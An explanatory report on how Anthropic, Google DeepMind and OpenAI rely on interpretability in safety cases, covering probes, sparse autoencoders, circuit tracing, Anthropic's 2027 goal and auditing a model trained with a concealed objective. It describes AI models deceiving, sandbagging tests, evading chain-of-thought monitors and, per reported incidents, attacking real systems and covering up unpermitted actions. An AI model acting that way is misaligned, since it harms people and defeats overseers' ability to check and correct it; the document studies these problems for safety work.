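# How far Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI rely on interpretability in their cases for safety

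## What a safety case is and what looking inside a model can add

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, as opposed to the text it produces or the actions it takes. The field exists because developers design a model's training process, but the model's behaviour emerges in billions of numbers whose individual roles no one chose. Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and OpenAI (the GPT models) all do interpretability research and publish reasons for believing that their models are safe enough to use, but how far the research supports those reasons differs from company to company. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his company the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Google DeepMind treats interpretability as one aid to other safeguards, and OpenAI's published case relies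 on training, containment and monitoring.

### Safety cases and where the companies put theirs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and car makers, hospitals and builders of high-rise housing have since adopted it.

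*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an imaginary chatbot. The objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause such an event, and lists those capabilities. The evidence consists of test results and reports from outside testers. The scope covers who can use the model and how much it may improve, through better prompting, tools or further training, before the developer has to write a new case. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to make the case that it is safe.

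The argument is the part of a safety case that people most easily leave out. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticise one published template for AI because it gives no reasoning to connect test evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Good test results don't amount to a safety case without an explanation of why those particular results are enough.

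None of the three companies puts all of this into a single public document for each model. Each has a standing policy for all its advanced models and publishes its findings on particular models elsewhere. Anthropic's policy is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Each of its system cards reports the testing of one model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that system cards do not assess overall risk, which Anthropic does in periodic Risk Reports. The July 2026 version of the policy also provides for outside review of these reports.

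Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind tests models for dangerous capabilities and adds security and deployment safeguards to models that have them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case that could result for deliberate misuse. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model cannot do the harm. In a "red teamed" case, the model could do the harm, and the developer uses attempts to break the safeguards as evidence that they hold well enough.

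OpenAI divides its practices between the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets capability thresholds, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. Under the second, OpenAI documents why it accepts a model's risks and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This is close to a safety case in substance, but OpenAI still treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" in its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

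Scattering the material in this way makes it harder to judge. Buhl and colleagues point out that to make a safety case, a developer must show both that it has followed its own policy and that following the policy keeps risk acceptable. When the policy is in one document and the test results are in another, readers often have to make the second argument themselves, and it can be unclear which conclusion a finding is meant to support.

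Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers argue for safety mostly from tests on a finished model. They say aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions at every stage of design, and that test flights are only one part of the argument. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this complaint. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover reinforcement learning (training by reward) but not deployment.

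### Behaviour, written reasoning and internals

The evidence in an AI safety case comes from three sources. Developers watch what a model does in tests, read its chain of thought (the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act), and can examine the numbers the model computes along the way. The first two are black-box evidence, since collecting them requires only the model's text and actions, while the third is white-box evidence because it comes from the model's internals.

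All three companies' policies rely mainly on tests of behaviour, which work well for many questions. For example, it is informative if a model cannot complete any step of a cyberattack despite serious efforts to help it. But tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. Amodei observes that the only way to discover a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model past its restrictions, is to stumble on one that works. Because of this limit, OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

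Deception is harder to test for, because the tests rely on the model's behaviour, which may itself be deceptive. Amodei compares questioning a model about its honesty to asking a person whether he is a terrorist. The answer may teach you something, but you would not rely on it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The lowest of OpenAI's three risk tiers for loss of control covers a mild form of this, in which a model can recognise an evaluation when prompted and may underperform when told to.

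Internal evidence matters even for an inability case, which argues that a model is safe, whatever it represents inside, because it cannot do harm. The developer infers this inability from the model's failure to do harm in tests, and the inference fails if the model underperformed on purpose.

Written reasoning covers part of the gap. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a monitor reading its reasoning can catch cheating that the output alone would not reveal. Monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what it can observe, depends on the model writing such things down, which nothing guarantees. The model can leave out a consideration or reach its answer by a route that never appears in the text. OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control includes the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring altogether.

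Internal evidence is appealing because it does not depend on the model's own account of itself, but people can interpret only a fraction of it. The size of that fraction depends on the method.

### From text to activations

Software first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. It then updates every vector in a series of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens and also transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

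Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. They change with each text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training, so in principle the activations record how the model handled a particular text.

Trying to interpret the numbers in the record one at a time mostly fails. Amodei recounts that Anthropic's researchers found a few neurons (single units of the network) with a clear meaning, while the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each one as a direction, a pattern spread over many neurons, provided that few concepts are active at once. The methods below all work with these directions.

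### Four ways to work with activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from activations. To build one for harmful intent, researchers collect texts that they have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model, and save the activation vector *h* from a chosen layer. They then fit a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

comes out near 1 for the harmful texts and near 0 for the rest. The dot product multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. So a probe takes in an activation vector and gives out one number. It is cheap to run, because the model has already computed *h*.

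A probe can detect only the properties its makers thought to label. It may also respond to something that merely accompanies the property, such as vocabulary common in the harmful examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists as an unsolved problem that probes detect correlations, which may not be what drives the model's behaviour.

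A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that takes in an activation vector and gives out a much longer list of components, nearly all of them zero, together with an attempt to rebuild the original vector:

*f* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *Df* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are tables of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a common version, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ·Σ*f*, where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many active components. Researchers hope that each component, usually called a feature, will then match one concept. A person or another AI model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a name for it. Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, including one for hedging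 or hesitating. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

The reconstruction is imperfect. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million components, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues. The autoencoder evidently failed to capture much of what the model uses.

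Autoencoders can also miss individual concepts. Those trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat conversations have one. On one grammar task, though, a single feature was more accurate than the dataset's official labels. In a safety case, finding a feature for deceit and seeing it active is at least a lead, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model does not deceive.

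Circuit tracing maps which features activate which others as a model responds to a particular prompt. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin.

A model that had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would give the same one-word answer as a model that first worked out the state, and that answer contains no written reasoning to tell them apart. Tracing the circuit shows which of the two happened. In a safety setting, the hidden middle step might be "this is a test" instead of "Texas". The difficulty is finding enough circuits. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found only a small number, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

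Steering changes activations where the other methods read them. It takes in an activation vector *h*, a direction *v* (from an autoencoder, say) and a strength α, and substitutes

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

so that the model carries on from the altered vector. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in conversations that had nothing to do with it.

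Steering can also be used to check the other methods. If the model uses the Texas feature to reach its answer, suppressing that feature should make "Austin" less likely. If nothing changes, the map was wrong or incomplete. But strong steering can put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

### Would the conclusion survive without it?

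A system card may contain pages of interpretability results even though its safety conclusion rests on other evidence. The question for each company is therefore whether its safety conclusion would still stand without the interpretability evidence. The answers fall into four degrees of reliance.

Interpretability evidence is necessary if the conclusion fails without it. For example, a developer might admit that its model recognises most tests, and conclude solely from inspecting the model's internals that the model has no hidden aims. Without the inspection, that conclusion would have no support. Amodei hopes interpretability will move towards this role in the long run. He expects a "brain scan" for lying, power-seeking and other flaws to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

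Supporting evidence strengthens a conclusion but is not its only basis. Shah and colleagues describe monitoring for misuse that can use the model's activations, classifiers that score the likelihood of harm, and people checking outputs. Without the activations, the monitoring would catch less misuse, but the argument for it would still hold.

Interpretability is diagnostic when it explains a problem that other methods found. For example, if a model deletes files without permission in a test, researchers might look inside it to learn whether it misread the instruction or represented the deletion as forbidden and went ahead. They change the training accordingly, and the developer then relies on new behavioural tests to clear the model. Interpretability work is research only when it plays no part in any safety conclusion. The Dallas circuit is an example, because it showed researchers how a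 model answers a geography question but no claim about the model's safety depends on it.

These degrees apply to particular claims, so one company can rely heavily on internal evidence for one risk and hardly at all for another. They also depend on what other evidence there is. For example, a developer might have two monitors, one that reads the chain of thought and one that reads activations, either of which would be enough. The activation monitor is then merely supporting, because the conclusion stands without it. If the model's written reasoning stops being informative, the activation monitor becomes necessary.

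How far a company's safety case relies on interpretability depends on how much the company uses it in actual decisions about release and, increasingly, about training. The company's ambitions and the size of its research programme are poor measures of this. A public goal shows what a company hopes to be able to do, and research may or may not produce something usable. Amodei himself concedes a gap between "abstract theory" and "practical value". A company may publish admired work on circuits and still clear its next model entirely on behavioural tests. It may also use internal evidence day to day without making interpretability a headline goal. For example, OpenAI runs classifiers on activations as part of its live monitoring, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

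## Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027

Anthropic has the most ambitious public goal for interpretability of the three companies. Amodei stated it in one sentence of an essay published in April 2025, writing that Anthropic wanted to reach by 2027 the point at which "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". In much of the rest of the essay, he argues that developers need this ability.

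### The case for looking inside

Ordinary software does something because a programmer wrote the instruction. Models contain no such instructions, and Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI arise because people don't understand how models work, and would be much easier to address if people did.

One such risk is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Developers who cannot see the model's internal mechanisms cannot predict this behaviour well and struggle to rule it out. For the same reason, they lack evidence that might show how serious the danger is. Researchers had shown by 2025 that models can lie when training pushes them, somewhat artificially, to do so, but according to Amodei nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world use. The remaining arguments were theoretical, and some people find them thoroughly convincing while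 others find them laughable. Amodei sympathises with both groups. He thinks interpretability is the most likely way to find a "smoking gun" for the dangers of autonomous AI, if one is ever found.

Interpretability could also help prevent misuse. If developers could see how a model stores and releases dangerous knowledge, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically instead of one at a time, and to list what the model knows. That would strengthen an inability case, because the developer could point to knowledge that the model lacks.

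Amodei also lists problems that have little to do with catastrophe. Banks cannot use an opaque model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. Models predict DNA and protein sequences well without giving biologists much insight. If AI systems ever deserve moral consideration, people could not trust their reports about their own welfare, since training might have taught them to seem content.

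The argument is strongest on deception. A model's own answers cannot show that it is not deceptive, and further training may make matters worse. Developers reward behaviour they approve of, so a model with bad aims that behaves well earns the same reward as a model with good aims. Training can therefore teach a model to appear aligned without making it so, and any test that resembles the training has the same weakness. On this view, developers need evidence that training has not already shaped.

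Amodei wants developers to use a "brain scan" of the model alongside training, the way a doctor uses an MRI. The doctor scans the patient, prescribes a drug, then scans again to see whether the drug is working.

In a footnote he gives a second, more exact comparison. Interpretability should be the test set for alignment, he writes, and the usual training methods the training set. A test set is a batch of examples that researchers keep out of training so that they can tell whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its training data. He concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on what interpretability shows them. He also concludes that they should avoid consulting interpretability too often during one training run, because each look that leads to a change in training leaks a little of the test into the training process.

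An example shows the reason for the first rule. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a feature for deceit is active. The model might become more honest, or it might start to represent deceit in some other way that the feature does not pick up. The scan would detect no deceit in either case, so the developers could no longer use it to tell which had happened.

The two comparisons conflict. Doctors can scan a patient repeatedly because a tumour does not learn to hide from the scanner, but a model in training might, in effect, learn to do so. Developers therefore have to limit how often they repeat the cycle of scanning, treating and scanning again, which is the attraction of the medical comparison. Amodei thinks occasional use makes the scan less reliable much more slowly than training on it directly does, but he does not say how much use is too much.

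He also describes interpretability as one of several safeguards, and claims that it can check the others from outside.

### A goal, a bet and a judgement

People often confuse three statements about the future in the essay. The first is Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. Second, Amodei would "bet strongly" that, on the field's current trajectory, interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. Third, he expected that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

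Amodei's bet of five to ten years from April 2025 gives a date between 2030 and 2035, at least two years after the goal falls due. He does not explain the gap. Perhaps he thinks that detecting most problems is much easier than diagnosing very advanced systems. I think it fits the essay better that he based the goal's date on when he expects powerful AI to arrive and the bet's date on when he expects the science to be ready. He describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, and he worries that there may not be 5 to 10 years left. Either way, anyone who cites the 2027 goal as Anthropic's forecast attributes to Amodei a confidence that he expressed only about the 2030s.

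The goal is also not a condition of release, and Amodei attaches no consequence to missing it. He calls it "likely" that formal scans will become a key part of testing, but he does not promise to hold back a model that lacks a scan. His judgement about ignorance is not such a promise either, because it concerns only total ignorance, and Anthropic's researchers could already trace some of a model's reasoning when he wrote.

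His other proposals confirm that he was not planning around a delay. He asked for more researchers, light-touch laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China. He argued that if democracies had a lead of one or two years over China, they could "spend" part of it on getting interpretability to work. He doubted that companies in democratic countries would slow down for safety, given how much money AI is worth.

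### What "most" and "reliably" leave open

Amodei does not define "most" or "problems" in Anthropic's goal. "Most" could refer to kinds of problem or to individual cases, and a rude answer could count the same as a hidden plan for sabotage. Nobody knows the total number of problems in a model, so nobody can directly measure what share of them a method has found.

"Reliably" needs at least two numbers: how often the scan finds a problem that is there, and how often it raises a false alarm. Some invented figures show how much depends on them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain serious flaw, and the scan gives a false alarm on 5% of sound models. If *p* is the initial chance of the flaw, *d* the rate of detection and *a* the rate of false alarms, the chance that the flaw is present after a clean scan is

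*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

A clean result from a scan that detects the flaw 51% of the time, which is literally "most" of the time, lowers the chance that the model has it from 10% to about 5.4%. If the scan detects the flaw 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. A developer might reasonably release a model based on the second result, but the first should hardly change anyone's mind.

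An average detection rate over all problems would also hide failures to detect deliberate deception, which matter most here. If deception is the hardest problem to find, a scan might find nine faults out of ten and miss deception every time. The scan would meet the goal as worded but fail at the task for which Amodei argues interpretability is needed.

One way to measure detection is to plant known flaws in a model and count how many investigators find. Anthropic had already run an exercise like this, in which several teams, some with help from interpretability tools, found a flaw that colleagues had introduced. But success on planted flaws does not give a detection rate for flaws that arise on their own.

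Amodei seems aware that the standard does not exist yet. He opposed any law requiring companies to scan their models at that stage, because it was not clear what such a law should ask them to do. A company that sets itself the goal faces the same difficulty. He also argues that interpretability is not all-or-nothing and that every advance makes it easier to find problems. That is plausible if interpretability supports other evidence, but it helps less if a scan alone has to show that a model is safe. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability will ever be reliable enough for that.

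### Interpretability in the Responsible Scaling Policy

A company can make a goal binding by writing it into the policy that governs its releases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed a lot since 2023, and interpretability is only a small part of it.

Anthropic's (2026) online history of the policy includes the non-binding plans it published in October 2024 for safeguards against misuse of more dangerous models. The plans had four layers: access controls, classifiers that check users' prompts and the model's answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks.

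Evidence from a model's internals fit more naturally with another duty under the old policy. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had mitigated them. This was close to a safety case for misalignment, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could write one for a capable model without addressing Amodei's question about deception.

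Anthropic never had to do so under that version. On 10 February 2026 it announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had earlier promised. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the policy. As GovAI explains, Anthropic no longer commits to making the affirmative case, and instead recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at a new, higher threshold.

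The new threshold concerns a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic mentions interpretability only once in the main text, in connection with this threshold. It plans to carry out systematic alignment assessments, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability and adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods". The grammar leaves some doubt about whether interpretability is part of the assessment or a way of checking it, but Anthropic's wording elsewhere suggests that it is part of the assessment.

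This sentence is in the column of the policy that sets out what Anthropic plans to do itself. The next column contains its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which do not include interpretability. Anthropic recommends there that developers make a strong argument that their models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It expects the argument to combine internal restrictions and code review, monitoring of what the models do, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive, but it does not say where the evidence about deception should come from. Anthropic adds that by this stage AI systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be good at deception, so developers should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. Amodei raises almost the same worry, but he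 proposes interpretability as a remedy.

In the terms used for degrees of reliance, "meaningfully incorporating" requires, at most, that interpretability serve as supporting evidence. Anthropic could include a substantial interpretability study in an assessment and still base its conclusion on the model's behaviour. The commitment is also weaker than its place in the policy suggests. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments that Anthropic makes elsewhere, largely in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals in that document are "not hard commitments" but public targets on which the company grades itself.

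Amodei's example of a model that would need a brain scan was one at AI Safety Level 4, a tier in the old policy above the protections Anthropic had in place. In February 2026, version 3.0 stopped specifying safeguards for such tiers, because Anthropic had come to think that fixed lists of controls were too rigid. GovAI reports that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. So by the time interpretability entered version 3.0, missing a safeguard no longer obliged Anthropic to stop in the way the old policy had implied.

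Two revisions followed in April 2026. Anthropic's summaries describe a clearer definition of the research threshold, a reminder that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit, and new powers over outside review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies. They list no change concerning interpretability.

### The goal that Anthropic retired

The May 2026 copy of the roadmap set a date for the work the policy had mentioned. It listed a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", due on 1 October. The Constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes the kind of entity it wants Claude to be and the principles it hopes Claude will follow. Anthropic would keep the public text up to date and check its training data against it. It would also assess whether Claude's behaviour was in line with the Constitution's spirit, and these assessments would "incorporate findings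 from our interpretability research". Anthropic would test its assessment methods on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

Interpretability was thus one clause in a wider goal about alignment, and that clause set no level of performance. Anthropic could satisfy it by including interpretability findings, whatever they showed and however much of the model they covered.

On 19 October 2026, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". It said it wanted more time to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment, and promised to publish more of its thinking. It did not say that interpretability had fallen short, and reported that interpretability methods had become "an important part" of how it assesses alignment and that all recent system cards include evidence from them.

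Its account of the other parts is more mixed. The Constitution was current and public, and Anthropic's automated assessment now treats agreement with it as a core measure. The company had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models and published the results in Risk Reports, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had run the check on a representative sample of training data and found nothing its existing reviews had missed, so it stopped running the check routinely. A later re-run flagged nothing.

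I think Anthropic mostly met this goal and then decided it was a poor one, though one part, testing methods on models with known flaws, was admittedly only partly done. That part matters for interpretability because it comes closest to measuring how often the methods succeed, and so to giving "reliably" a meaning.

The same update covers Anthropic's goal of building an internal system to attack the company's safeguards and do better than the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic tested the system on 8 questions and 3 generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. Anthropic declared the goal complete ahead of its target of January 2027. It had chosen a standard in advance and could say whether it had reached it, whereas the interpretability clause offered no comparable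 standard.

Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four main areas (the others are security, safeguards and policy) without a dated goal. The only commitment left in that area is a minimum one, that Anthropic will update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Anthropic still expects to be doing "systematic alignment audits" consistently by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, although the roadmap no longer sets a goal for them. Anthropic thinks such automation is plausible as soon as early 2027.

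In March, GovAI identified a general weakness, which is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. GovAI still viewed the roadmap favourably, because a public list lets outsiders see what the company is attempting. The October update supports both points. Readers can see that a goal is no longer listed and what Anthropic says it achieved, but they have to rely on the company's own judgement that interpretability is "important" to its assessments.

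### From full understanding to work that helps soon

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026. The team's main aim used to be to understand fully how networks work by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the year before the update, it moved substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also adopted new ways of describing what Lindsey calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

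*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the older ambition as the hope of reading a network "the way we read a computer program". The ambition was still very far from a working brain scan. Even a perfect set of features would not be enough to read a network this way. A reader would also need to know how the features connect, and the connections pass through a space with too few dimensions to keep them all apart. This produces interference weights, which are strong links between features that do nothing useful, or do harm, and that can look like part of the model's reasoning. Some join features that never occur together in real text.

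Anthropic's researchers had suspected this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, where many connections went unused across millions of tokens. But until August 2026 they had no trained language model in which they could identify particular interference weights and measure their effect. They then trained one, a single-layer transformer far simpler than any model Anthropic sells.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. He writes that Anthropic needs interpretability now to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it in training and deployment, and anticipate how training will shape later models. Its researchers also worry that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the models are doing. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of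 these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability can help them find out.

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wanted interpretability partly because nobody had caught a model misbehaving seriously outside the laboratory. By December 2026 these incidents had given Anthropic real cases, and its researchers were spending much of their effort on finding the causes. The cases do not show that models have a general intent to gain power, which was the hardest part of what Amodei wanted to establish, but the researchers can now work backwards from known events.

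An investigator who knows that a model concealed its actions on a certain day can study the activations from that day, whereas the 2027 goal requires finding faults that nobody has noticed. The team's other main line of work, monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words, comes closer to the goal because a monitor has to detect new incidents. But it looks for particular kinds of problems as they occur, and does not certify before release that a model is free of them.

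None of this means the team has abandoned the goal. Detecting most problems doesn't require fully understanding the network, just as a doctor can read a scan without fully understanding the body. To meet a 2027 deadline, a team might well do what Lindsey describes and drop the slowest research to concentrate on what will work within 18 months. But the change makes the more complete scan that Amodei hoped for in the long run less likely, unless other methods can produce it faster.

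### Where the 2027 goal stands

Amodei still includes interpretability in his public arguments, but gives it a smaller part. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In 2025, he had doubted that such a slowdown was possible and hoped instead to speed up interpretability research. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he has proposed for the extra time: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. He concedes that current interpretability methods remain limited.

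The outlet also reports that Amodei favours checkpoints, under which a developer whose model reaches a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. Such a rule could make evidence from a model's internals necessary for the first time, if the properties included honesty and regulators did not accept good behaviour as proof of it. According to the outlet, Amodei proposes checkpoints in general terms and does not tie them to interpretability.

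In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. The 2027 goal covered only what a scan could find, not whether developers would then hold the model back.

It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds itself to the date. The goal appears neither in version 3.0 of the scaling policy nor in the October roadmap, where the company publicly grades its progress. Lindsey's horizon of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028, which overlaps with the goal's year but does not commit the team to meeting the goal. The deadline is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean the start of that year or the end. If it means the start, Anthropic had four weeks left when the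 team published its new priorities.

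## How Anthropic uses interpretability to audit models before release

Before Anthropic releases a model, it runs an alignment assessment, a set of tests for aims and behaviour that its developers did not intend. In 2026 examining the model's internals became a regular part of that assessment. Anthropic's researchers had already practised on a model in which they had planted a flaw.

### The hidden-objective experiment

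In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to pursue a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of its training. The first used invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly found in every reward model (a model that scores answers during training). Some of the biases were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were not, such as a reluctance to advise people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the biases when answering users and to conceal that it was doing so.

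Someone who used the model for long enough might notice it adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. To win, an auditor had to find the single cause of all the odd behaviour, which was that the model had learned what reward models would score highly and did those things.

Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model. Three could inspect its internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer can, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also tried unusual prompts and searched the data. The experiment showed that access to a model's internals and training data helps, but not how much interpretability contributed.

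Later work suggests that much of the human teams' success came from the training data. Researchers replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat the same investigation many times. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained on data without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first kind of autoencoder may be little more than an elaborate way of searching the training data for incriminating passages. A developer auditing a real model would not know which passages to include, and there might be none if the model had pieced its objective together from many innocent documents.

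### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method meant to work without such data. An NLA turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, whereas a sparse autoencoder breaks it into features that somebody then has to interpret.

The method uses three copies of one model. The first, the target, stays fixed and supplies the activations. The second, the verbaliser, takes in one activation vector *h* and writes a description of it, no longer than about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its best guess at the original vector, *ĥ*. Training reduces the average value of

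‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor cannot restore it and the error rises. Training therefore favours informative descriptions, even without labels for what the activations mean. Earlier methods trained models to answer questions about activations, which required examples with known answers.

Fresh copies of the model produce nonsense at this task, because the verbaliser hasn't been trained on inputs with an activation in place of a word. The researchers first collect activations from many snippets of text and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a model would be attending to at the end of each snippet. They train the verbaliser to go from activation to summary, and the reconstructor to go from summary to activation. Then they train the pair together on the reconstruction error, without the summaries. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary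 way, by adjusting its weights to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with more reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions and a penalty for drifting too far from readable text.

The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the description is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The head start typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. The best still miss about a fifth of the variation in the activations.

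The reconstruction error does not measure whether a description is true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code that tells a human reader nothing. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the plain meaning of the words. However, the quality of the writing declined during training, and the researchers think that enough further training would probably produce a code eventually.

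### Benchmark results and known errors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the hidden-objective model, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and an NLA whose training data left out the invented documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor found the objective in 12 to 15% of attempts with the NLA and in under 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor prompted the model into one of its quirks, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and read in the NLA's output that the quirk was a known bias of reward models. The NLA could describe the quirk this way because it began as a copy of the audited model and so inherited what that model had learned from the documents. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic data had features for single biases but none for the idea that connects them.

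The gain was narrower than the figures suggest. An auditor that could search the pretraining data often found the invented documents almost at once by looking for "reward model", and the NLA added nothing. NLAs helped auditors explain the odd behaviours but not discover significantly more of them. Success also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read one just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research on the same model had located the reward-model concept. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but never that concept. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have such research to guide the choice of layer.

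A success rate of 15% is also far from the "reliably" in Anthropic's goal for 2027. With the same invented figures as before (a 10% initial chance of a flaw and a 5% false alarm rate), a clean result from an audit that caught 15% of flawed models would lower the chance of a flaw only to about 9%. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 15% success rate, would have a better than 90% chance of at least one success. But attempts that miss a flaw for the same reason are not independent, and in a real audit nobody would know which of the 20 reports was correct.

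NLAs also produce false claims, and further training did not reduce the rate. One NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included a source that was not in the text. Researchers can catch this sort of error by checking the text, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm anything important by another method.

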